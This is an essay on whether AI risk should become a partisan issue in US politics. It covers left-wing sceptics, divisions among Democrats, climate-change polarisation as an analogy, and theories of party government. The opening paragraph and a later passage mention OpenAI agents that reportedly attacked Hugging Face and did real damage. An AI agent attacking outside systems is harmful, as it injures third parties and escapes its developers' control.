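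Bender and Gebru's technical argument has become weaker since 2021 because companies now connect language models to tools that let them act. Such a system can cause harm whether or not it understands language. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did real damage. Bender and Gebru could fairly answer that OpenAI built those agents and is responsible for what they did. That is a good argument for holding companies liable, but it doesn't show that companies can always control such agents.

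Left-wing journalists have taken up a looser form of this scepticism. In *Corporate Democrats Are Foolishly Surrendering the AI Fight*, for example, Jeet Heer of *The Nation* (2025) wrote that there are good reasons to think AI is a financial bubble, and that people are losing their jobs to it. Both could be true if employers replace staff with software that does the work badly. But Sanders's figure of 100 million jobs becomes harder to believe the less useful AI turns out to be.

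### Whether extinction warnings distract from present harms

Researchers can test the sceptics' complaint that fear of extinction distracts people from present harms. If the complaint is right, people who hear about extinction should worry less about bias, false information or lost jobs.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether warnings of catastrophe make people less worried about AI's immediate harms. They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total and registered their plans in advance, so that they couldn't later choose an analysis to suit the results. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or promoted its benefits. Those who read about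 catastrophic risk became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. Participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about extinction.

This is good evidence against the simplest version of the complaint, that people have a fixed amount of worry and fear of extinction uses it up. But a few headlines in a survey are a mild treatment compared with years of news coverage. The critics whom *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* describes were also mostly concerned with money and official attention. They believed that people who fear extinction had recruited more students, won more funding and placed more advisers in government. Hoes and Gilardi's participants could take on a second worry without giving up the first, but a Senate committee that spends a month on superintelligence has a month less to spend on hiring software, and a survey of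 the public can't settle whether that kind of displacement is happening.

Some people who fear uncontrollable AI also complain about priorities, comparing work on biased algorithms to rearranging deckchairs on the *Titanic*. This comparison supports working on extinction risk first only if the danger is real, which the sceptics deny.

### Replies to the sceptics from the left

Some socialists think people with either fear should oppose the same enemy. The journalist Garrison Lovely argued this in a cover story for the socialist magazine *Jacobin* in early 2024. He said an obedient machine that could do any job would be an employer's ideal worker, because it would take no breaks and never join a union, so investors have an enormous incentive to build one quickly. Its owners would then be very reluctant to switch it off, even if it became dangerous. He concluded that the quarrel between the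 two camps hides a more important divide, between people trying to make AI more profitable and people trying to make it more human.

Some readers replied that capitalism is not the real problem. The Soviet Union had no shareholders but still had the Chernobyl disaster and an anthrax leak from a weapons plant at Sverdlovsk. A government in a race with a rival might take the same risks with AI. Lovely answered that governments must weigh growth against stability and public support, while a company can keep the profits from a risky technology and leave everybody else with the danger. This is plausible for ordinary pollution but less convincing for extinction, since the shareholders would die too, although they may not believe that and may expect a rival to build the AI anyway.

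Lovely also warned socialists that they would have no say over AI if they refused to take its future seriously. Dan Kagan-Kans revived this argument in a February 2026 *Transformer* article on whether the left was missing out on AI. He argued that left-wingers who dismiss AI as "fancy autocomplete" have handed the subject to right-wing populists, because most of the public can see that the technology is important. The writer Brian Merchant replied that the left already leads the opposition to AI.

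In *The Critics are Right*, Catherine Bracy mostly sided with Kagan-Kans. She runs TechEquity, which leads a coalition of more than 40 left-leaning groups that campaign for AI rules in California. She thinks the left has good policies but talks about them badly. Progressives say "algorithmic bias" and "surveillance capitalism", while conservatives talk about children, love and what it means to be human. The most compelling argument she had heard for regulation came from Steve Bannon.

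Bracy says it doesn't matter politically whether machines are close to human intelligence, because AI is changing society either way. That may be true for winning elections, but lawmakers still have to decide which rules to write. A law against discriminatory hiring software and Sanders's ban on superintelligence would each leave the other problem unsolved. Someone who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy will want to use scarce votes to pass the hiring law.

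Activists also disagree about whether to oppose AI or to take it over. *At Netroots Nation, Progressives Divided on AI* (Jackson, 2026) reports that some activists at a conference in Atlanta in April 2026 argued for a "people's AI" outside Silicon Valley's control. People who fear that AI could cause human extinction would care little who owned such a system if nobody could control it.

Bracy did find allies at a meeting in New Orleans that the Future of Life Institute organised for people from "Bernie to Bannon". She had never met 97 percent of those present, who included religious leaders, right-wing influencers and a mother whose child had died after talking to a chatbot. The group wrote a joint declaration that combined limits on corporate power with protection of the family.

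### Democrats who want rules without a halt

Most elected Democrats want some limits on AI companies but oppose a pause. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia called the data centre moratorium "idiocy" in March 2026, arguing that it would let China move faster. Trump's allies make the same argument, though Democrats have mostly opposed their plan to override state AI laws.

Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the committee that handles technology, has sought agreement with Republicans. In 2024 she and the Republican Todd Young proposed giving the government's AI Safety Institute a basis in law. In 2025 she helped defeat the freeze on state AI laws, but the following spring she signalled she was open to negotiating over the White House's framework. *Transformer* reported this as a break with her party. Negotiating makes sense for someone who wants a lasting federal law,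 since one party can rarely pass one alone.

Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, has moved the furthest towards regulating AI. In 2024 he vetoed a bill from his own party that would have made developers of the largest models guard against catastrophic harm, arguing that it could give the public a false sense of security because smaller models might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed a milder law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans. In November 2026 he published a long report in favour of tough oversight, which Dan Walters, in a column carried by The Signal, took as a hint that he would run for president on the issue. Newsom accused Trump of "allowing the fox to guard the henhouse" and said he was willing to call a special session of the legislature to pass AI rules.

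That complaint could apply to almost any harm from AI. Newsom's predecessor, Jerry Brown, was much more specific, saying that terrorists might use AI to engineer a disease that kills hundreds of millions of people. Newsom may also find it hard to be strict about AI. Walters points out that California relies on taxes from people who got rich from the AI boom, and the legislature's budget analyst has warned of severe shortfalls if the boom ends.

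### Disagreements before and after the victory

Democrats had been arguing about the AI industry for a year before the midterms. Axios' *Democrats' divide over AI frames a debate for 2028* (2025) found one group that wanted to embrace AI to beat China and win data-centre jobs. Axios' *Inside Democrats' AI division* (2026) reported that advocacy groups had attacked Hakeem Jeffries, the party's House leader, for setting up an AI commission whose leaders they considered too close to the big technology companies. By August the party still had no stated vision for AI, according to Axios' *Democrats' AI strategy is MIA* (2026).

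Money was one reason for caution. Futurism (2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report that strategists had advised candidates not to antagonise pro-AI interests. Another reason was concern about losing voters. *The Political Cleavage Rotated and AI Has Bisected It*, by Saunders, describes the view of Vorland, a veteran of the Obama and Biden years who now works with the technology industry, that attacks on tech had cost the party working-class voters and young men. Polling by David Shor in November 2025 gave the seven largest technology companies an average net favourability of +34, while "Big Tech" as a category scored -2. These results show that people like the products more than the label, but not that they want the companies to build whatever they choose.

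Other Democrats had already decided to confront the industry. The Bulwark's *Dems to America* named Senator Chris Murphy of Connecticut among those who thought the party needed a clear message on AI, and found that the party was moving towards more regulation. The midterm victory encouraged them. Casar called the result an "early tremor of a much bigger AI earthquake", and Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts joked that technology executives would need to plant forests to replace the paper used for their subpoenas. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) also lists Democratic winners whom the industry had helped in their primaries.

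One of these contests set people who fear catastrophe against the populist left. In the March primary, the progressive Nida Allam challenged Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, a co-chair of Jeffries's commission. A political fund that supports stricter AI rules and has ties to Anthropic spent more than $1.6 million to help Foushee win. Sanders's adviser Faiz Shakir has since accused AI safety groups of "coziness around AI development". Sanders and these groups both say they want to prevent extinction, but he wants to stop the leading AI companies, while some of the groups are backing candidates with money linked to one of those companies.

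Sanders plans to reintroduce his superintelligence ban in January, but he will have to persuade his own side first. In March he told reporters that the Democratic leadership was not taking AI "anywhere near as seriously as it should", according to NOTUS's *Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez Want to Halt Data Center Production*. The new members will not settle the matter for him, because progressives won Senate races in Michigan and Maine but moderates won in Kansas and South Carolina. About half of the voters who backed Democratic House candidates called themselves moderates. Representative Ro Khanna of California, who is considering a run for president, told Cappelletti and Sloan that the party should have "an ideological brawl" over its direction in 2028 (*Democrats' victory was clear. The party's future is not*).

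## The case for keeping AI risk out of party politics

Many people who fear extinction from AI don't want either party to adopt their cause. They would rather have some allies in each party than the whole of one, because they think a party split would keep Congress from acting in time. Their argument has four steps:

1. Once an issue becomes part of what it means to be a Democrat or a Republican, people judge claims about it by who makes them.
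2. If one party adopts the warning about AI, supporters of the other party, roughly half the electorate, will reject it whatever the evidence.
3. Congress can rarely pass a lasting law without votes from both parties, and politicians seldom vote for something their own supporters reject.
4. Dangerous AI may arrive within a few years, so there is no time to wait for one party to win overwhelmingly or for opinion to recover.

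Research on climate change supports the claim about loyalty. *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* (2021) argues that voters who follow party cues may do so "mechanically", without much concern for accuracy. Most people are no better equipped to assess AI than they are to assess climate science. The claim about Congress is also sound, given the filibuster and the president's veto. The claim about time is much less certain. If dangerous AI is thirty years away, one party could win the argument slowly, as parties have on other issues.

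The argument is weakest where it assumes that party loyalty will lead people to reject policies outright. Americans have fought over guns along party lines for decades, yet most people in both parties want to keep guns from anyone under a domestic-violence restraining order. A split over AI might similarly leave some agreement, perhaps on testing whether models can help terrorists make a bioweapon. Someone who thinks such tests would be enough can tolerate a party split more easily than someone who thinks only a worldwide halt to AI development would be enough.

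### What supporters recommend

Supporters of this view don't want to avoid politics altogether. Anyone who asks governments to license AI companies or sign a treaty with China is already doing politics. They want campaigners to avoid the political fights they don't need, and they recommend that campaigners:

- endorse no party, and stay out of public arguments about unrelated subjects such as immigration, housing and the Middle East
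- find spokespeople in both parties, who can explain the danger in terms their own side cares about
- hold yearly briefings for politicians of both parties, and give new findings to journalists of different leanings at the same time
- set up a confidential database to which AI companies report their mistakes, modelled on the one for American aviation, and press for a law that makes companies report incidents to the government
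- bring experts and companies together to agree on standards before the parties take positions
- neither join nor attack the campaign against biased software, which many conservatives associate with the left.

One campaigner illustrates the advice to avoid unrelated subjects with an astronomer who finds an asteroid that may hit Earth. Between television interviews, she keeps posting her opinions on zoning. Even if she is right about zoning, people will wonder how worried she really is about the asteroid, and anyone who disagrees with her has a new reason not to listen.

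Several of these ideas come from the effort to protect the ozone layer, which never became much of a party issue. Scientists had clear and immediate evidence of a hole, and industry helped work out the remedy. Nobody has comparable evidence that AI will cause extinction, so supporters hope well-documented incidents will persuade people. The attack on Hugging Face was one such incident, and it alarmed Hawley but not Trump.

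People who fear extinction from AI also disagree about how to treat the left. Some think keeping their distance from it was a serious mistake. They argue that the left is warier of the profit motive, and that many safety-minded engineers who lacked that wariness took jobs at companies that are now racing each other. Others think campaigners should stop courting the left and concentrate on Republicans, who hold the presidency and are harder to persuade.

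### How climate change became a party issue

People who want to keep AI risk out of party politics often cite climate change as a warning. Environmentalists presented it in non-partisan terms, as a threat to everyone's children, but Americans still divided over it by party.

Since 1997, pollsters have regularly asked Americans whether the effects of global warming have already begun. *The Political Divide on Climate Change* (Dunlap, McCright and Yarosh, 2016) collects the answers up to 2016, and Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.* gives those for March 2026.

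| Year | Republicans who say the effects have begun | Democrats who say so | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 48% | 52% | 4 points |
| 2001 | 49% | 61% | 12 points |
| 2008 | 42% | 76% | 34 points |
| 2016 | 41% | 75% | 34 points |
| 2026 | 28% | 82% | 54 points |

The gap in 1997 was small enough to be due to chance. Since then, belief has risen from 48 to 61 percent nationally but fallen by 20 points among Republicans. Some of that fall may be due to believers leaving the party.

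The parties also used to agree more about the cause of rising temperatures. In 2001, 52 percent of Republicans and 72 percent of Democrats blamed human activity, according to Gallup. By 2026, the figures were 28 and 90 percent. The parties also disagree about policy. Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026) reports a Pew survey in which 87 percent of Democrats and 31 percent of Republicans wanted the federal government to do more about the climate. The gap has been at least 51 points throughout the decade that Pew has asked this question.

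Democrats and Republicans disagreed more about global warming if they were better educated. Dunlap and colleagues found that between 2001 and 2008, 58 percent of Democrats without a college degree thought the effects of global warming had begun, compared with 43 percent of Republicans without one. Among graduates, the figures were 79 and 49 percent, a gap twice as large. They attribute this to motivated cognition, the tendency to accept information that suits one's politics and reject information that doesn't. That is discouraging for anyone who hopes to keep the parties together by informing the public. But the pattern first appeared in the early 2000s, when the parties were already moving apart, so informing the public may work better before a split.

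In 2008 both presidential candidates, the Republican John McCain and the Democrat Barack Obama, accepted that humans were warming the planet. Science News' *(Political) party animals* reported that the sociologists Riley Dunlap and Aaron McCright thought a McCain victory might offer the best chance of winning over sceptics. They thought Republicans might resist if Obama won and cited science to justify expensive policies. Obama won, and the share of Republicans who thought the effects of warming had begun fell from 42 percent in 2008 to 29 percent in 2010. The prediction about Obama seems to have been right, though a deep recession also made Americans less worried about the climate in those years. Nobody can know whether McCain would have persuaded his party if he had become president.

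### Who drove Republicans away

Dunlap and colleagues mainly blame an organised campaign of denial for the party split over climate change. Fossil fuel companies, conservative think tanks and sympathetic media feared that accepting the science would lead to regulation, so they used a few dissenting scientists to make the evidence look disputed. After Obama's election, wealthy donors helped turn the Tea Party, a conservative protest movement, against climate legislation. Republicans were also becoming more uniformly conservative, and therefore more hostile to regulation in general.

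Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, give more weight to the Democrats. They combined nearly 200 opinion polls with a computer analysis of news coverage, and found that climate scepticism, including among Republicans, rose and fell with the messages that party leaders, especially Democrats, sent through the news. In their experiment with 3,000 Americans, Republicans who read that Democratic politicians endorsed climate science became more sceptical of it, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *How Liberal Elites Have Cued Climate Polarization*, a plainer account of the research.

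Democratic politicians appeared in climate news far more often than climate change deniers did. Only 8 percent of the articles gave denial equal standing with the science or openly favoured denial. Democrats at times appeared in more than half of climate stories, nearly always calling for action, while Republicans sent mixed messages. Under George W. Bush, fewer than 20 percent of Republican messages cast doubt on the science. Al Gore, the former Democratic vice president, released his documentary *An Inconvenient Truth* in 2006. The following year he featured in more than half of Fox News's climate stories, so many conservatives were learning about global warming from a politician they had voted against.

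The polls don't settle the dispute. Between 2005 and 2008, when Gore was most prominent, the gap on whether warming had begun grew from 23 to 34 points, but only because more Democrats believed it, while Republican belief barely changed. Over the same years, the share of Republicans who thought the news exaggerated the problem rose from 50 to 59 percent, which suggests a reaction against Gore. Republican belief fell most steeply in 2009 and 2010, when a Democratic president wanted a climate law and the campaign against it was at its height. Both explanations would predict that fall. They are also compatible, since the Breakthrough Institute article accepts that organised denial may have influenced Republican politicians, even if it rarely reached the public through the news.

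The two explanations have different implications for AI. If Democratic messengers drove Republicans away, it is risky for Sanders to be the best-known politician warning of extinction, and campaigners urgently need Republicans who will give the same warning. If an industry campaign was the main cause, even careful campaigners can still lose, because companies that dislike regulation will pay to make the issue partisan.

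If AI risk becomes a partisan issue, careful wording probably won't win over the side that dismisses it. Dunlap and colleagues reviewed dozens of studies that tried to make climate change more appealing to conservatives, for instance by presenting it as a matter of national security, and found modest effects at best. In the one study that also showed people a message denying climate change, the denial reduced belief in climate change and the reworded messages had no effect.

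### How AI differs from climate change

Climate scientists reached a consensus long before the public divided over climate change, but AI researchers have no comparable consensus on the risk of extinction. *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, published on Schneier on Security, describes how even people who warn about AI disagree about what to fear. A Republican who doubts that AI will kill everyone is therefore not rejecting settled science in the way that one who denies global warming is.

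The lack of expert consensus also complicates the argument for non-partisanship, because a voter who rejects the warning is a loss only if the warning is well founded. Someone who thinks the risk is tiny could see Republican resistance as a useful check on a panic. But disagreement among experts probably makes a party split more likely, because it leaves voters with even less to go on besides their party.

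Political spending on AI is also less one-sided than the fossil fuel industry's spending against climate laws. Gage counts $72.3 million in spending by AI-focused political groups in the 2026 elections. Groups that want light regulation spent $27.9 million of it, with large donations from Andreessen, his business partner Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Groups that want stricter rules spent $44.4 million. Some of their money came from unions and party donors, but Anthropic alone gave $40 million to a non-profit in one of their networks. No oil company funded climate campaigners on that scale. This funding makes it harder for the industry to unite in denying the risks, but it also lets critics portray warnings about AI as corporate self-interest.

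Finally, surveys in late 2025 found Republicans and Democrats about equally worried about AI in daily life, though they differed on regulation. This is encouraging, but the parties' voters also nearly agreed on climate change in 1997, and eleven years later they were 34 points apart. If a split over AI took as long, Congress might have enough time to pass a law. But that delay isn't guaranteed, and Trump is already encouraging his supporters to treat warnings about AI like warnings about climate change.

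### Alliances across the parties

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The signatories included Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, who agree on little else. The statement is more specific than the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI, but it leaves out who would enforce the ban and what would happen if China refused, and Bannon and Rice might well disagree about both.

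A few weeks earlier, Hawley and Blumenthal had introduced a more detailed proposal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would require developers of the most advanced systems to submit them to a Department of Energy testing programme, which would look for dangers including loss of control. Developers that refused could not release their systems. The bill shows that a conservative Republican and a liberal Democrat can agree on legal text about the danger, though it has only two sponsors and would need sixty votes to overcome a Senate filibuster.

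Other alliances are narrower. Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) reports that Greg Casar, who leads the House progressives, was seeking common ground with libertarian Republicans on AI surveillance. The two groups have long cooperated against government spying, so this required little change from either. The same article describes Humans First, a group that wants limits on AI and says it represents Trump's base. A source told Axios that nobody in the group has "any access, visibility, or influence in the White House".

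The most expensive attempt at non-partisanship is the Public First network, which Anthropic has supported with $40 million. Gage says the network believes both parties "have to own the issue", so it runs one fund for Democratic candidates and another for Republicans rather than endorsing nobody. In November 2026 its Democrats won, but most of its Republicans lost, with Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska an exception. Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats that year, so these losses are weak evidence of what Republican voters think of AI rules. But they leave the network with fewer allies in the party it most needs to persuade.

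### Divisions inside both parties

These alliances are possible because the quarrel over AI doesn't follow the usual line between the parties. Saunders, a political scientist, draws it as a line that cuts across both. Among Democrats, Sanders, the unions and advocates of breaking up big companies stand on the sceptical side, while Newsom and the donor Reid Hoffman stand on the other. Among Republicans, Hawley and Bannon face Andreessen, Sacks and Vance. Gage prefers six factions:

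- the tech right, which wants companies to build freely
- the AI safety movement, which fears catastrophe
- AI ethics advocates
- AI populists, who object to the people who control AI more than to the technology
- MAGA populists, Trump supporters who distrust big technology companies
- pragmatists, who concentrate on the wording of bills.

Another way to describe the division is populists against defenders of established institutions. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026) finds this more useful than describing it as a philosophical debate about human dignity. Republicans were supposed to be the populist party, but the article argues that Trump's AI order served the economic elite at the expense of consumers. That gave populists in his own party a reason to side with Democrats.

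Positions on sharing AI's profits are just as mixed. According to Saunders's *Everyone Agrees the AI Dividend Should Happen...and That's Kinda the Problem*, Trump and Sanders both favour some form of public ownership, Elon Musk favours cash payments, as Sam Altman once did, and populists on both sides want to protect jobs.

But left-wing and right-wing populists may disagree on policy even when they oppose the same companies. Saunders compares Hawley with Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under Biden. They complain about big technology companies in similar terms, but she tried to block mergers while he has concentrated on banning TikTok and changing the law that protects websites from lawsuits over what users post. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* describes the populist right's proposals as vague in places, especially on labour, which is an awkward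 subject for Republicans. A coalition of populists could probably stop a bill that both wings hate. Writing their own bill would be much harder, because they would have to choose between strengthening unions, protecting children and limiting what the most powerful models can do.

Both parties are divided internally over AI, but that may not last. Saunders meant his May 2026 map of the divisions to describe politicians, donors and policy experts, not ordinary voters. He has argued for decades that once leaders make the difference between the parties clear, voters move to the party that matches the views they already hold. If he is right, voters could still make AI a party issue, and campaigners who cultivate a few sympathetic Republicans may only delay this.

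Some groups are also trying to create a party split. Tomorrow Together, one of the populist groups Gage describes, is led by veterans of Democratic politics, including Rob Flaherty of Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign. The populists want to make the Democrats the party that stands up to the AI industry. Campaigners who want to keep AI risk non-partisan can stay quiet about their views on housing, but they can't stop a party from taking up a popular cause.

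### Agreement that leaves voters out

When leaders of both parties agree about AI, voters who disagree with them have nobody to vote for. The two parties could settle on weak federal rules that override stronger state laws, and politicians might praise the deal as a bipartisan success. Someone who wanted a halt to AI development would then find both parties offering the same policy.

Keeping an issue out of party conflict can also keep it out of public view, which tends to help well-connected insiders. Leicht, in *The Devil You Know*, argues that this is how the tech right gained so much influence over Trump's AI policy. It offered him expertise, commercial ties and campaign money, and in return he let it shape policies that few voters cared about. Unlike religious conservatives and populists, the tech right can't deliver votes in important states, so its influence is likely to shrink if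 AI becomes an issue that decides elections. People who want strict rules may therefore gain from the publicity of a party fight.

Supporters of non-partisanship have a partial answer. An issue can be prominent without belonging to a party, and the Statement on Superintelligence was an attempt to attract public attention. The parties could also agree that AI might escape human control but compete over the remedy, with one proposing strict licences and the other making companies pay for the harm they cause. Voters would then have a choice, and neither side would need to dismiss the danger.

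It would be better for the parties to disagree over AI policy while accepting the same evidence than to split over whether the danger exists or leave the matter to a quiet deal between their leaders. But Republicans and Democrats would have to argue fiercely about policy without their supporters coming to distrust the evidence, and they did not manage this with climate change. Advocates of responsible party government, the doctrine that parties should offer distinct programmes and answer for them at elections, would accept the risk of such distrust to give voters a clear choice.

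## The case for giving voters a partisan choice

Some people think Democrats and Republicans should disagree about AI policy, because most citizens can influence decisions about AI only by voting, and they lose that influence if the parties agree. Party leaders might still choose well, but voters could not punish them for choosing badly, because the other party would do the same thing.

### Responsible party government

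The classic version of this argument is *Toward a More Responsible Two-Party System*, which a committee of the American Political Science Association (APSA) published in 1950. The political scientist E. E. Schattschneider chaired the committee. The American parties were then loose alliances of state organisations, and voters could learn little from a party label about what a candidate would do. The committee quoted Senator William Borah, who had said in 1923 that any man who could win a Republican primary was a Republican, even if he believed in free trade or wanted to abolish private property. Voters face a similar problem on AI today, since a vote for a Republican might elect an ally of Marc Andreessen or an ally of Josh Hawley.

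In the opening part, *The Need for Greater Party Responsibility*, the committee described how party government should work. Each party commits itself to a programme before the election. The winning party's members then stay united enough to carry it out, while the opposition criticises them and prepares an alternative. At the next election, voters judge the governing party on the results of what it did and what it failed to do. A party that ignored AI and then faced a disaster could not excuse itself by saying it had never promised to act.

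The committee distrusted coalitions that regularly cut across party lines. Politicians often form them after an election, so voters have no chance to approve them and can't tell whom to blame later. This counts against the alliances that campaigners for non-partisanship admire. If Congress passed Hawley and Blumenthal's bill to test advanced AI systems, and the tests then missed a dangerous one, voters who wanted to punish somebody would have no party to vote against.

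The committee still accepted bipartisan foreign policy, and quoted the columnist Walter Lippmann's view that this takes two organised parties with recognised leaders. A treaty with China to limit AI would need such leaders, because each would have to win their own party's support. That would be hard now, since both parties are divided over AI.

Schattschneider went further than the committee. He wrote in 1942 that "modern democracy is unthinkable save in terms of the parties" (quoted in the encyclopedia entry *Political Parties*). He gave his fullest reasons in *The Semisovereign People* (1960), where he compared politics to a street fight. The crowd usually decides who wins, so the weaker fighter has a reason to draw bystanders in and the stronger one to keep them out. He argued that pressure groups mostly represent business and the better-off and do best when few people are watching, whereas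 a party must involve far more people because it has to win elections. He wrote that "the people are powerless if the political enterprise is not competitive", according to the study notes in Wikisum's *Schattschneider*.

He didn't expect the public to understand every issue. He compared the public to a rich man who owns too many businesses to supervise, but who can still give orders if his managers put clear options in front of him. Voters are in much the same position with AI. Hardly any could say whether a company's safety tests are adequate, but they could choose between a party that would make the tests compulsory and one that wouldn't.

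Schattschneider's street fight analogy fits AI policy quite well, because investors gained influence over it while few voters were paying attention. But drawing voters in through party competition doesn't remove the influence of money, since candidates need donors.

The 1950 committee also expected clear programmes to make debate more reasonable, and it doubted that the parties would move further apart, because it saw no real ideological division among American voters. That prediction looks bad today, since the parties have become much more united and distinct, and their supporters like each other less. *More Than Red and Blue* (APSA and Protect Democracy, 2023) uses the word "responsible" in a different sense. It defines a responsible party as one that treats its rivals as legitimate and holds back from using all its legal powers when doing so would damage democracy. In the report, the APSA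 president who began the project regretted the "lamentable role" that parties had played in undermining democracy.

This doesn't refute the argument for choice, since the parties may have become hostile for other reasons. America has also never had everything the committee wanted. The parties now offer distinct programmes, but the filibuster and the president's veto often stop the winning party from carrying out its programme. If Democrats promised AI rules, won Congress and then passed nothing, voters could not easily tell whether the party had broken its promise or been unable to keep it.

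### Defences of partisanship

The Harvard political theorist Nancy Rosenblum (2009) argues in *On the Side of the Angels*, her summary of a book with the same title, that public debate achieves little until parties organise it. Parties pick some concerns out of a great many and set these against each other so that people can see the consequences. According to Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, which introduces a debate on her work, Rosenblum set out to overturn the common view that the best voter is an independent who stands above the parties and the best policy is one that both sides support.

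Somebody needs to turn voters' different concerns about AI into a specific programme. A parent worries about a child's conversations with a chatbot, a translator about losing work, and an engineer about extinction. All three may want AI rules, but they haven't agreed on any. A party that wanted all three votes would have to say which rules it would pass first and who would pay for them, and its opponents would look for flaws in the plan.

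The same process could work against people who fear human extinction from AI. Rosenblum acknowledges that parties exclude some concerns, and a party looking for votes on AI will probably win more by focusing on electricity bills and jobs. It might then campaign hard on AI but do nothing about the risk that systems will escape human control.

Rosenblum values the conflict itself. In *Glorious Traditions of Anti-Partyism and Moments of Appreciation*, part of a blog symposium on the book, Rosenblum (2009) traces this view partly to the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume. Hume tried to judge the Whigs and Tories impartially, but she points out that his impartiality only made sense in relation to those two parties. Similarly, someone who wants to judge AI policy fairly needs opposing positions to judge between.

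She also thinks partisans accept that their rivals will sometimes govern, which other political movements may not. In a 2009 Rorotoko piece about the book, *On the Side of the Angels*, she describes a commitment to "regulated political rivalry" and to taking turns in office. Losing an election is bearable because the losers can try again. This argument works for taxes, which a later government can change, but it has a serious weakness when the issue is extinction. If the winning party allowed companies to build an AI that killed everyone, no later election could correct the mistake. The argument is stronger for the years before anyone can build such a system, when a party could lose one election, win the next and still pass its rules in time.

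Russell Muirhead, in *The Promise of Party in a Polarized Age* (2014), defends party loyalty, because people who abandon their allies over every disagreement can't achieve much together. White and Ypi (2011), in *On partisan political justification*, ask to whom people justify their policies, in what circumstances they work out their reasons, and how they make those reasons inclusive and persuasive. They conclude that partisanship is indispensable in each respect. The head of an AI company can justify a safety plan to a board of directors, and an expert can justify one to other experts, but a party has to justify its plan to millions of people who know little about AI, while a rival party tries to show that it is wrong.

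Brink Lindsey, then at the libertarian Cato Institute, agreed with much of Rosenblum's argument but sided with the critics of partisanship. In *A Brief Reply to Rosenblum* (Cato Unbound, 2009), he explained that she was looking at parties in general, while he was looking at American policy debates as they were. This distinction matters for AI because, even if democracy is impossible without parties, a fight between today's Democrats and Republicans could still make AI policy worse.

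In *What Kind of Identity is Partisan Identity?*, Ruckelshaus tells good partisanship from bad by separating "political" partisanship from "social" partisanship. He argues that the harms of polarisation resemble those of treating a social identity as fixed, which leaves people less free to act and less willing to compromise. Someone who votes Democratic to get AI licensing can accept a different licensing plan from a Republican, which is much harder for someone who judges the plan by the party that proposed it.

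None of these theorists was writing about AI, and nobody seems to have worked out in any detail what their arguments imply for extinction risk. Most of them assume a society will survive its mistakes and learn from them.

### Where dissent goes when the parties agree

Chantal Mouffe, a Belgian political theorist, thinks agreement between the main parties is dangerous. In *On the Political* (2005), she argues that conflict is a permanent part of politics, and that democracy can turn enemies into adversaries, who fight hard but accept each other's right to exist. For this to happen, the parties must offer real alternatives. If they all move to the centre, voters who disagree with them will look for someone else to represent them, and may choose someone who treats opponents as enemies.

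One of her examples is Austria, where the two largest parties governed together for much of the post-war period. The far-right Freedom Party could present itself as the only real opposition, and in 1999 it won about 27 percent of the vote. Austrians were also arguing about immigration and the European Union at the time, so the main parties' cooperation was probably only one reason for the Freedom Party's success.

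In *Ruling the Void*, the Irish political scientist Peter Mair (2013) reached a similar conclusion about Europe as a whole. He argued that the gap between citizens and leaders was feeding populist movements, and he was struck less by hatred of politicians than by indifference to them. *Peter Mair on the death of parliamentary democracy* (Merrick, 2015) reprints an extract that gives Tony Blair as an example of a politician who encouraged this indifference. In 2000, while prime minister, Blair said that he had never really been in politics. A review of Mair's book in the London Review of Books observes that Americans complain about partisanship while Europeans complain that their parties are all the same.

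Mair also criticised proposals to hand more decisions to experts. The economist Alan Blinder suggested in 1997 that bodies like America's central bank might take over parts of health and welfare policy. The political scientist Giandomenico Majone argued that politicians think only as far as the next election, so experts would deal better with long-term problems. Mair worried that such proposals leave voters with less and less to decide.

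Majone's argument for independent regulators is unusually strong for extinction risk, which is technical and may demand costly action years before anything goes wrong. An independent regulator could also keep its rules in place when the government changes. But if AI companies gained control of the regulator, as industries sometimes do, voters would have no quick way to replace it. Whether to delegate therefore depends largely on whether short-sighted politicians or experts controlled by industry are the greater danger.

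Mouffe's warning is harder to apply to AI in the United States, because dissenters there can win a party's nomination through a primary without founding a new party. Both Hawley and Bernie Sanders criticise AI companies from inside the existing system. If leaders of both parties agreed to let the industry do as it liked, voters' anger would probably show first in primaries rather than in an American equivalent of the Freedom Party.

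### People who apply the argument to AI

Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier, who write about technology and democracy, made the clearest call for giving voters a choice on AI. In *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (March 2026), they called AI "a political issue that voters must decide on". They cited a May 2025 survey in which more than 70 percent of likely voters wanted state and federal regulators to have a role in AI policy. In a December 2025 poll by Navigator Research, support for more regulation exceeded opposition by 48 points. Despite this support, Trump signed an order that same month telling his administration to sue states over their AI laws and withhold money from them.

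They concluded that candidates of either party should take up the cause and that voters should hold them to account, so they were not asking for a party split as such. The harms they listed were lost jobs, a risky concentration of investment, the political power of large companies, and damage to journalism and education, but not extinction. Their main remedy was to make AI companies pay for the harm they cause. This is a sensible way to deal with lost jobs, but it would not work for extinction because no company could pay for that afterwards.

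Britain has already had an election in which the parties offered different AI policies. Tucker (2024), in *If you care about AI, this is who you should vote for*, an essay published by the European Consortium for Political Research, compared the manifestos for the general election of July 2024:

| Party | What it offered on AI |
|---|---|
| Labour | Robust regulation for companies with the most powerful models; a law against sexually explicit deepfakes |
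| Conservatives | Freer innovation, with a claim to lead the world in AI safety |
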